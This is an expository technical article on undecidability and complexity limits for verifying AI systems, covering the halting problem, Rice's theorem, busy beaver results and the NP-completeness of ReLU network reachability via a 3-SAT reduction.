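# Undecidability and complexity limits on verifying AI systems

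## What does it mean to verify an AI system?

Verifying an AI system means proving that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, on every input in some stated set. Testing checks the system's results on only some of those inputs. Two branches of theoretical computer science establish limits on verification. Computability theory, which dates from the 1930s, studies which questions an algorithm can answer at all. Complexity theory, which took shape in the 1960s and 1970s, studies how much time and memory an algorithm needs to answer them. Both apply to AI because a verifier is itself a program, and whether a system ever behaves in a given way is a kind of question that researchers in these fields have classified in detail.

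### Testing a network and verifying it

Many of the results concern ReLU networks, in which each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get z, and outputs max(0, z). A unit is therefore either inactive (output 0) or active (output z), and the whole network is a linear function as long as no unit switches between the two.

Suppose a network with two units compares readings x₁ and x₂ from two sensors that measure the same quantity. One unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output y is their sum, which equals the gap between the readings. The network labels the input "fault" if y is at least 1 and "normal" otherwise. The specification is that every input with both readings between 0 and 0.9 gets the label "normal".

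A tester might draw a million random points from the box and find that all of them come out "normal". A verifier can split the box into two cases. Where x₁ is at least x₂, one unit outputs 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.9. The other case is symmetric, so the specification holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the readings can go up to 1, the claim is false, because at (1, 0) and (0, 1) the gap is exactly 1 and the network reports a fault. A uniformly random point has zero probability of hitting either corner, so a million of them will almost certainly still come out "normal", and the test results will look the same whether the claim is true or false.

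Verifiers for larger networks also split the problem into cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The verifier passes the linear part of the problem to a linear-programming solver. If the result is inconclusive, it picks one unit, treats "active" and "inactive" as separate subproblems, and runs the solver on each. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 units.

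### What a verifier has to deliver

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that violates the specification. It is *complete* if it certifies every system that satisfies the specification, which *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes as raising no false alarms. It should also *terminate* with an answer on every instance. Some definitions include termination in completeness. For example, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier complete only if it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Separating the two properties is useful because some verifiers have only one of them.

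It is easy to meet only some of these requirements. A verifier that rejects every system is sound, one that certifies every system is complete, and both always terminate, but neither is useful. For the specification "this program eventually finishes", a verifier can run the program and certify it once it finishes. This verifier is sound and complete, but it never answers if the program runs forever.

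The limits apply to achieving soundness, completeness and termination together with a feasible amount of computation. Existing neural network verifiers already trade off completeness against speed. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), complete verifiers rely on case splitting that takes exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete ones replace the splitting with a polynomial-time approximation and so fail to certify some safe networks.

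### The halting problem

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances, such as "does this program halt on this input?" An algorithm decides the problem if it halts with the right answer on every instance. A problem is *decidable* if such an algorithm exists and *undecidable* otherwise.

Proving that no algorithm can do a task requires an exact definition of "algorithm". Alan Turing gave one in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and an unlimited tape of cells, which it reads one at a time. For each state and symbol, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Mathematicians of the period proposed several other definitions, and all of them proved equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can simulate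 every Turing machine, given unlimited time and memory, as ordinary programming languages can.

The halting problem can be proved undecidable by contradiction. Suppose a procedure H always answered correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts with its own text as input. If H answers yes, q loops forever. If H answers no, q stops. Now suppose we run q on its own text. If q halts, H answers yes, so q loops forever. If q does not halt, H answers no, so q stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

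Textbooks usually credit this argument to Turing. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that his paper contains neither the halting problem nor this argument. Stephen Kleene gave the argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a program ever prints a given symbol. This is arguably a better example for verification, because it concerns whether a program will ever do one particular thing.

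It also shows how undecidability carries over from one problem to another. A *reduction* from problem A to problem B translates each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. An algorithm for B would then solve A as well, so B is at least as hard as A. To reduce halting to printing, we write a new program that runs a given program p on an input x, suppresses any "#" that p would print, and prints "#" itself if p stops. The new program prints "#" exactly when p halts on x. The same reduction works for other actions, such as deleting a file or sending a message, and Rice's theorem extends the undecidability result to every non-trivial question about the function a program computes.

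Some undecidable problems are still *semi-decidable*, meaning that some algorithm confirms every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. Halting is semi-decidable because if a program halts, running it will eventually show that. The opposite property, that a program never halts, is not even semi-decidable. If it were, we could decide halting by running both procedures side by side until one of them answered. So if the specification is that a program never takes some forbidden action, watching it run on a given input will eventually expose any violation on that input, but no sound procedure certifies all the programs that comply.

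The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. A general method for deciding whether a machine halts would have settled a question that occupied mathematicians for over three centuries.

### Complexity classes

A decidable problem may still be infeasible to solve in practice. Complexity theorists classify decidable problems by how the amount of computation needed to solve them grows with the instance size n, usually in the worst case. By convention, they treat polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as feasible and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as infeasible.

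A tiling puzzle provides an example for every class that matters here. The player gets a finite set of square tile types, with a colour on each edge, and unlimited copies of each type. The player must fill a rectangle so that touching edges match, the border is white, and a prescribed tile is in the top-left corner. *The Complexity of Tiling Problems* (Schwarzentruber, 2019) collects the results. The number n is written in unary, as n strokes, and counts towards the size of the instance at that length.

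| Class | Problems in it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | solvable in polynomial time | Can you fill an n × n square, if at most one tile type ever fits next? |
| NP | yes-answers have short, quickly checked certificates | Can you fill an n × n square with any given tile set? |
| co-NP | no-answers have short, quickly checked certificates | Is it impossible to fill the n × n square? |
| PSPACE | solvable with polynomial memory | Can you fill a strip of width n, of some height? |
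| NEXP | yes-answers have certificates of exponential length, checkable in exponential time | Can you fill a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ square? |
| EXPSPACE | solvable with exponential memory | Can you fill a strip of width 2ⁿ, of some height? |

The puzzle fits so many complexity classes because tiles can record a computation. Each row represents the tape of a Turing machine at one moment, and the matching rules force the row below to represent the tape one step later. The grid's width therefore represents memory, and its height represents time. The puzzle becomes undecidable on an infinite grid.

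Each example is *complete* for its class, meaning it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. (P needs a more restricted kind of reduction.) A complete problem is therefore as hard as any in its class. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm for filling n × n squares would yield one for every problem in NP.

### Why violations are easier to prove than safety

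The difference between NP and co-NP matters a good deal for verification. If a network violates its specification, some input produces the violation, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. For the sensor network on the larger box, the pair (1, 0) alone proves the claim false.

Inputs are real numbers, so a bad input could have infinitely many digits, and it would then not be a short certificate. This difficulty does not arise for ReLU networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), in its proof that checking a certain kind of narrow network is in NP, uses a procedure that guesses a fraction with only polynomially many digits, computes the output exactly and checks whether it lies in the target region. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, and deciding whether the network is safe is in co-NP. Papers often say that verification is NP-complete, normally meaning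 the search for a violation.

Safety usually has no such obvious certificate. Plenty of safe networks have short proofs, and the argument for the sensor network took only two cases. In general, though, a case-splitting verifier's proof is the whole tree of its splits, with a short calculation at the end of each branch to show that no bad input lies there. Isac and colleagues write that such proofs "tend to be extremely large". Their best method shrinks the proofs by 37% to 82% by removing unneeded steps, but this leaves open how fast proofs grow with the network. A better proof format might help, but there is reason to doubt that any format keeps every proof short. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that finding polynomial-size proofs of safety for all safe networks would amount to proving NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false.

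### How strong a limit is

Whether a limit on verification could ever go away depends on what kind of result lies behind it.

No future algorithm or faster computer can make an undecidable problem decidable. But undecidability arises only when something in the problem is unbounded, such as running time, memory or numerical precision. If a system has finitely many possible states and inputs, an algorithm can in principle check them all.

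Some decidable problems can be proved intractable without relying on any unproved assumption. This follows from the hierarchy theorems, which use a variant of the halting argument to show that machines with sufficiently more time can decide more problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* concludes that problems complete for exponential time or for NEXP are infeasible whether or not P equals NP. The same is true of problems complete for EXPSPACE. These results concern the worst case, so many individual instances may still be quick to solve.

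Results about NP-complete and co-NP-complete problems are conditional, because these problems are intractable only if P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Results about PSPACE-complete problems are also conditional, since nobody has shown that P differs from PSPACE. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a typical conditional limit. It shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not eliminate the hard cases. If randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all of NP, then no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on noisy versions of every network, even when the networks have one hidden layer whose units each take at most three inputs.

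Such assumptions can turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP about how long any algorithm must take to solve a standard NP-complete problem, was disproved in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on it. The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, so P ≠ NP remains a conjecture, and limits that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

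## What does Rice's theorem rule out, and what does it leave open?

A verifier usually needs to answer a question other than whether a program halts, but such questions are usually undecidable too. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if a question concerns only what a program computes, and the answer is not the same for every program, then no algorithm can answer it for all programs.

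### The theorem and its proof

A program computes a *partial function*, which gives an output for each input on which the program halts and is undefined on the rest. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on this function, so that two programs computing the same function either both have the property or both lack it. It is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem, in its usual modern form, is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. (Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs can list, but the idea carries over.)

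The proof is a reduction from halting. Let P be any non-trivial semantic property.

1. Some programs loop forever on every input, and they all compute the function that is undefined everywhere. Assume that this function lacks P. If it has P, work with "not P" instead, since an algorithm for one becomes an algorithm for the other by swapping yes and no.
2. Because P is non-trivial, some program g has it.
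3. Given any program p and input x, write a new program r. On input y, r first runs p on x and throws the result away. Then it runs g on y and returns g's output.
4. If p halts on x, r always gets as far as running g. It therefore computes the same function as g and has P.
5. If p never halts on x, r never gets past its first step. It computes the function that is undefined everywhere and lacks P.
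6. So r has P exactly when p halts on x, and an algorithm that decided P would decide the halting problem. No such algorithm exists.

Writing r takes only copying and pasting. Nobody has to run p or know what it does.

Take the property "never outputs the string DELETE". A program that loops forever never outputs anything, so it has this property, and step 1 tells us to use the negation, "outputs DELETE on at least one input". For g we can choose a program that always returns DELETE. The new program then works like the earlier one that printed "#":

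```
def r(y):
    p(x)
    return "DELETE"
```

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues build the same program, with a last line that is an instruction that harms humans. A later section discusses their conclusion.

Rice proved a stronger result that applies to prohibitions like this one. A property is not even semi-decidable if it holds for some finite set of outputs but fails for a larger set that includes it. A program with no outputs complies with any ban on outputs, but a program that produces a banned output violates it. Compliance with such a ban is therefore not semi-decidable, and neither is the property of never halting.

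### Which questions the theorem covers

Rice's theorem applies to properties that are non-trivial and depend only on the function a machine computes. Alfonseca and colleagues omit the second condition when they write that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. The number of states is a non-trivial property, but it is decidable because we can count the states in the machine's description.

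| Question about a program | Does Rice's theorem apply? | Decidable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it ever output DELETE? | Yes | No |
| Does it accept exactly one input, like a password checker? | Yes | No |
| Is its code longer than 500 characters? | No, not semantic | Yes |
| Does it halt on a given input within 1,000 steps? | No, not semantic | Yes |
| Does it use more than 500 cells of tape on a given input? | No, not semantic | Yes |
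| Does it ever execute line 40 of its code? | No, not semantic | No |
| Does it compute the same function as some program? | No, trivial | Yes |

Halting within 1,000 steps is not a semantic property because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. To decide it, we run the program for 1,000 steps. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College list whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of tape as a structural question. This is decidable because a machine confined to 500 cells has only finitely many configurations, so if it neither halts nor leaves those cells, it must eventually repeat one. But a question can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. Whether a program ever executes a given line depends on how the code is written, yet the halting problem reduces to it. If we put the line immediately after a call to a program p, the line executes exactly when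 p halts.

Questions about a program's behavior on all inputs remain undecidable even if we allow only programs that are guaranteed to halt, although we can find such a program's output on any single input by running it. Consider a program that takes a number t, runs p on x for t steps, and returns DELETE if p has halted by then and OK otherwise. It always halts, and it returns DELETE for some t exactly when p halts on x. Rice showed that every non-trivial property of the set of outputs is undecidable even for the primitive recursive functions, which we can compute with loops whose length is fixed before they start.

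### What the theorem leaves open

Rice noted the main limit of his theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For a single program, either the algorithm that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is correct, and the difficulty is finding out which. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

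A developer can also restrict the class of programs. Suppose every program in the class reads its input once from left to right, with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. We can draw the states as a graph, with an arrow for each symbol the program might read, and look for a path from the start state to one that outputs DELETE. This search always finishes and covers inputs of every length.

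If the class of programs has to stay unrestricted, a verifier can remain sound and always terminate by sometimes answering "don't know". For example, it could certify a program if every output instruction in the code prints a fixed string other than DELETE, and answer "don't know" otherwise. It would fail to certify a harmless program that contains an instruction to print DELETE but never reaches it.

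Finally, a search can still expose any violation, even when the specification covers infinitely many inputs. The searcher runs the first input for one step, the first two inputs for two steps each, the first three for three steps each, and so on, so that the search continues even if the program loops on some inputs. If any input leads to DELETE, this procedure will eventually find it. Rice conjectured that the properties an algorithm can confirm in this way are essentially those that finitely many outputs can establish. This is now part of the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

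### Every five-state machine

The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how far people can get on a problem that no general algorithm solves. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. If an algorithm could compute S(n) for every n, we could decide whether any such machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. But the halting problem is undecidable even for blank tapes, because a machine can begin by writing its own input, so no algorithm computes S.

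Some individual values can still be proved. S(1) to S(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this was the maximum, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted that nobody would ever do so. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues used the roughly 40 machines then unresolved to illustrate how hard containment would be.

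An online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic affiliation, determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes their proof, which is written in the proof assistant Coq. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach. The proof avoids these duplicates by starting with a machine that has no instructions. Whenever a machine reaches a missing instruction, the proof branches into all the ways of filling it in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

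Each machine then goes through a series of *deciders*, programs that return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". If one decider returns "unknown", the next one runs. Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration and has no step leading out of it. A machine that starts inside such a set can never halt, even if the set includes many configurations it never visits. Coq both ran the deciders and checked that they are correct.

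The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, each of which needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern, so a tester could watch it for the lifetime of the universe without seeing the pattern. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) gives a written proof for another. The Coq version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

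Thus the project combined search for the machines that halt, incomplete verifiers for most of the rest, and special arguments for the few left over. This is consistent with the undecidability of halting, because a finite list of machines always has a correct list of answers. But nobody could know beforehand whether people would be able to find and prove all the answers. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the community's monthly bulletin, reports that in July 2026 contributors finished translating the proof into a second proof assistant, Lean, and that Marcelo Fornet produced most of the translation with the AI model Claude.

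### Six states and more

For six-state machines, the same methods have run into an unsolved mathematical problem. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine called Antihydra, whose behaviour reduces to a simple calculation. It starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number n with 3n/2 and an odd number n with (3n − 1)/2, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts if, at any point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this at about 10 to the power of minus 224 million, but nobody has proved whether it halts. The rule resembles the Collatz problem, an unsolved question about repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1. John Conway proved in 1972 that a generalised version of that problem is undecidable, although this does not settle whether any particular case has a proof.

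Simulation is no help in general, because the longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Still, the list of unresolved machines keeps shrinking. At the end of October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gave an informal count of 998 unresolved machines, and 1,303 on a separate list kept by mxdys, the contributor who completed the five-state proof. AI systems now do part of this work. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used a system based on Google's Gemini models to study machines that nobody had analysed in writing. For eleven of them, the system found short arithmetic rules that describe the machine's behaviour exactly, and proved the rules correct in Lean. It is still unknown whether those eleven machines halt, but the problem is now a question about arithmetic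 for each one, which may or may not be easier to answer.

Larger machines can encode well-known problems. A 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, is false. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026, so we now know that the 744-state machine never halts. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

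For some individual machines, though, the usual axioms of mathematics, called ZFC, are not enough. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A machine can search through all proofs from ZFC and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, this machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. Blanchard and colleagues cite a machine of this kind with 748 states, for the closely related system ZF. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, reported that 230 states were enough by October 2026. So we can look for a special proof about a particular program, but one may not exist in a given system of axioms. Demonstrating this takes a rather contrived program, however, and the result has little bearing on the programs that engineers write on purpose.

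### Real computers have finite memory

A common objection is that none of this applies to physical machines, because every real computer has a fixed amount of memory. If a deterministic program with no further input can be in only N different states, then after N steps without halting it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. We can therefore decide whether it halts by running it for N steps.

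The objection is correct, but N is usually enormous. A program with 300 bits of memory, enough for about 38 characters of text, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would take about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The check needs little memory, only enough to run the program and keep a 300-bit counter. In general, deciding whether a program with n bits of memory halts is PSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore decidable when memory is finite but, as far as anyone knows, intractable in the worst case.

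Limiting the running time has a similar effect. The question "does program p halt on input x within T steps?", with T written in binary, can be answered by running p on x for up to T steps. This can take exponential time in the length of the question, because a number with n binary digits can be nearly 2ⁿ. The problem is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Any problem in EXP can be reduced to it by taking a program that solves that problem, changing the program to loop forever instead of answering no, and asking whether it halts within its known exponential time limit. The reduction runs in polynomial time because the limit is short when written in binary.

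In this case, a version of the halting argument proves the hardness without any unproved assumption. Suppose a procedure H decides whether a program halts within a given number of steps. We can then write a program d that takes the text of a program, n characters long, and uses H to decide whether that program halts on its own text within 2ⁿ steps. If H outputs yes, d loops forever; if no, d stops at once. When d runs on its own text, H cannot correctly output yes, because d would then loop forever. H must therefore output no, which is correct only if d takes more than 2ⁿ steps to stop. Since d spends nearly all of those steps running H, H needs roughly 2ⁿ steps, about as many as simply running the program. We can make d as long as we like by adding comments, so H must be this slow on at least one program of every sufficiently large length.

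The difficulty comes from bounds that can be written in a few digits but are so large that running a program for that many steps takes a very long time. A bound of 1,000 steps does not become hard to check for this reason.

### Is there a Rice's theorem for circuits?

A Boolean circuit is a finite arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates with n input bits. Every semantic property of circuits is decidable, because we can evaluate the circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs. An analogue of Rice's theorem would have to show that all non-trivial semantic properties are intractable instead, but some are not. For example, "outputs 1 when every input bit is 0" is semantic and non-trivial, and we can check it with one evaluation.

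Researchers have therefore looked for narrower versions. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* credits Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan with starting the search. They considered *counting properties*, which depend only on how many of a circuit's 2ⁿ inputs produce a 1. "At least one input produces a 1" is such a property, and deciding it is circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete. Borchert and Stephan proved that every non-trivial counting property is at least as hard as every problem in UP, the part of NP in which each yes-instance has exactly one certificate. This is an analogue of Rice's theorem, but a conditional one, because UP might equal P.

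Similar results exist for automata networks, which are finite systems whose units repeatedly update their states according to circuits. A fixed question about a network's dynamics, expressed in first-order logic, is NP-hard or co-NP-hard unless it is trivial in a suitable sense. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) details the kind of circuit construction used to prove such theorems, in which one template covers a family of questions.

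Boaz Barak and co-authors proposed a different analogue of Rice's theorem in their 2001 work on obfuscation, the rewriting of programs so that their code reveals nothing beyond what running them would. They suggested that if an efficient algorithm can decide a semantic property by reading a circuit, perhaps one can also decide it by only running the circuit on inputs of its choice. If that were true, access to the code would give a verifier no fundamental advantage over a tester. Proving it would prove P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, an algorithm could read a circuit and quickly determine whether it ever outputs 1, while a tester might need to try nearly all 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs.

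Barak and co-authors also found a reason to doubt the conjecture. Imagine a program A that returns a secret password when given a secret key and 0 otherwise, and a program B that takes another program's code as input and checks whether it turns the key into the password. Someone who has the code of both can feed A to B and get a yes, but someone who can only run them will almost certainly never guess the key, and so cannot distinguish A from a program that always returns 0. More elaborate cryptography extends the idea to circuits. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which most cryptography depends), this extension refutes the version of the conjecture in which the algorithm only has to be right on a restricted class of circuits. For those circuits, reading the code reveals facts about behaviour that no feasible amount of testing would.

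## How hard is it to check a single pass through a neural network?

Like a circuit, a feedforward network passes data through its layers once, in a fixed order, so it always produces an output and the halting problem does not arise. We cannot try every input, because the inputs are real numbers, but a ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so checking it is decidable. The problem is still NP-complete, even for networks much simpler than those in practical use.

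### The reachability problem

The *reachability problem* is to decide whether a given network maps any input in a given input region to an output in a given output region. Each region is described by a list of linear inequalities. To verify a network, we choose the outputs that the specification forbids as the output region, so the network violates the specification exactly when the answer is "yes".

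Robustness is a standard application. A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to that input never change the label. Suppose a network computes a score for each of ten labels, picks the label with the highest score, and labels an image "3". If each pixel may change by up to 0.01, the input region is a box around the image. For the label "7", the output region contains the outputs that satisfy one linear inequality, that the score of "7" is at least the score of "3". Nine such queries, one for each other label, check robustness at this image. *Iterated Narrow Networks* notes that the international competition for neural network verifiers uses specifications of this form.

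The *robustness radius* of an input is the size of the smallest change that can alter its label. The sensor network from the first section outputs the gap between two readings and reports a fault if the gap is at least 1. For readings of 0.7 and 0.3, the robustness radius is 0.3, because raising the first and lowering the second by 0.3 gives 1 and 0.

Linear inequalities cannot express every property a developer might care about. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the example of an X-ray classifier. Bounds on each pixel can describe all images close to a given X-ray, but no short list of inequalities on pixels describes the images that show a hairline fracture. The hardness results below therefore apply to a rather weak specification language, and any language that includes it is at least as hard to check.

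### Why a violation has a short certificate

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues stated that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. To show that the problem is in NP, they proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they did not show that a bad input would have only polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, fixed the proof by guessing which units are active instead of the input.

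The certificate is one bit per unit, marking the unit as active or inactive. Each unit receives a weighted sum z, which includes its constant. For a unit marked active, we require z ≥ 0 and set its output equal to z. For a unit marked inactive, we require z ≤ 0 and set its output to 0. These constraints and the inequalities for the two regions form a linear program, which we can solve in polynomial time. Any solution contains a bad input. Conversely, if a bad input exists, running the network on it produces a pattern of active and inactive units whose linear program has a solution.

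Suppose both readings in the sensor network range from 0 to 1, and we want to know whether y can reach 1. If we guess that the unit for x₁ − x₂ is active and the other is inactive, the linear program requires x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. Its only solution is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so y can reach 1.

This proof also supplies the bound that was missing in 2017. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one with only polynomially many digits, so guessing the input works after all.

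The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the ReLU units. A network with k ReLU units requires solving at most 2ᵏ linear programs, so ten units require at most 1,024, however many inputs and purely linear units the network has. For any fixed bound on the number of ReLU units, checking reachability takes polynomial time.

### Encoding 3-SAT in a network

The other half of the proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance is a formula made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Take this formula with two clauses:

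(A or B or not C) and (not A or not B or C)

The network gets one input for each variable, a, b and c, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable such as "not C" becomes 1 − c. Each clause gets one ReLU unit, which computes 1 minus the sum of the clause's three terms and replaces a negative result by 0:

- r₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = max(0, c − a − b)
- r₂ = max(0, 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c) = max(0, a + b − c − 1)

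A clause's unit outputs 0 if at least one of the clause's terms is 1, and outputs 1 if all three are 0, so we can treat the output as a penalty for breaking the clause. At (0, 0, 1), for example, A and B are false and C is true, which breaks the clause "A or B or not C", so r₁ is 1. The assignment (1, 0, 0) satisfies both clauses, so both penalties are 0. If the inputs are restricted to 0 and 1, r₁ + r₂ can be 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

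But a network accepts any real number. If every input is 1/2, every term is 1/2, whether or not it is negated. The terms of each clause then add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so no clause incurs a penalty. This happens for every 3-SAT formula, including unsatisfiable ones, such as the formula with all eight possible clauses on A, B and C. With this encoding the answer is always "yes", so the reduction fails.

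The input region cannot exclude 1/2, because any linear inequality that holds at both 0 and 1 also holds at every point between them. The network itself has to detect such inputs. Sälzer and Lange do this with two extra units for each input x, max(0, 1/2 − x) and max(0, x − 1/2), whose sum is the distance between x and 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, this distance is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The output of the repaired network is the sum of these distances minus the penalties:

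y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| − r₁ − r₂

With three inputs, y cannot exceed 1.5. It reaches 1.5 only if all inputs are 0 or 1 and no clause incurs a penalty, so the output region is y ≥ 1.5.

| Input (a, b, c) | Sum of distances | r₁ | r₂ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0), satisfies the formula | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1), breaks a clause | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
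| (0.9, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the same construction gives a network with 2n + m ReLU units, and y can reach n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Writing down the network takes polynomial time, so reachability is NP-hard.

Katz and colleagues noticed that inputs between 0 and 1 were a problem, but their remedy did not work. They computed max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) for a small number ε and accepted x if the result lay between 0 and ε. This test accepts every number from 0 to 1. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 1/2, both terms are 0, so x is accepted. The 2021 extended version of their paper fixed this differently from Sälzer and Lange, but it still lacked the bound on the number of digits.

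If the forbidden region in this construction is y ≥ n/2, the network is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Deciding whether a network is safe is therefore co-NP-complete, which is the reason to doubt that every safe network has a short proof of safety.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network's output y never comes close to the forbidden region. Assume that each clause has three different variables, which does not make 3-SAT easier. Round each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let t be the total distance moved. The rounded point breaks some clause, and that clause's penalty is at least 1 there. Returning to the original point lowers that clause's penalty by at most t and lowers the sum of distances from 1/2 by t, so y is at most n/2 − 1 everywhere. The maximum is n/2 for a satisfiable formula and at least 1 lower for an unsatisfiable one, so a small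 error in the calculation would not hide the difference.

### Shallow, sparse and narrow networks

The network above has a single hidden layer and a single output, so reachability is hard even for shallow networks. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verifying networks with one hidden layer and one output is co-NP-hard for any input region that contains an open set, which roughly means any region with some volume.

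Sälzer and Lange show that the hardness does not depend on the particular weights used in the construction. For any positive fractions c and d, reachability is NP-hard even for networks whose weights and constants are all −c, 0 or d, for example −1, 0 and 1. It also remains NP-hard if each unit has at most two incoming connections with non-zero weight. Convolutional networks are no harder than plain ones in this sense, because their convolution and pooling layers are also piecewise linear.

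*Iterated Narrow Networks* restricts the width instead. Reachability is NP-complete for networks with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. A formula with a thousand variables cannot have one input per variable, so the construction stores a string of bits in the digits of one number, and the layers read the digits one after another. It writes each bit as a base-4 digit, 1 for 0 and 3 for 1, so 101 becomes 0.313. Ordinary binary would not work because 0.0111… and 0.1 are equal, so two different strings would share a number. The first digit also jumps from 0 to 1 at that number, and a ReLU network cannot compute a jump because its output is continuous.

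Checking a network with one hidden layer is hard if it can have many inputs. It is also hard when there are only four inputs, if the network can have many layers.

### Networks with few inputs and few layers

Checking a network with few inputs and few layers takes polynomial time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists the regions on which the network is linear and solves linear programs on each.

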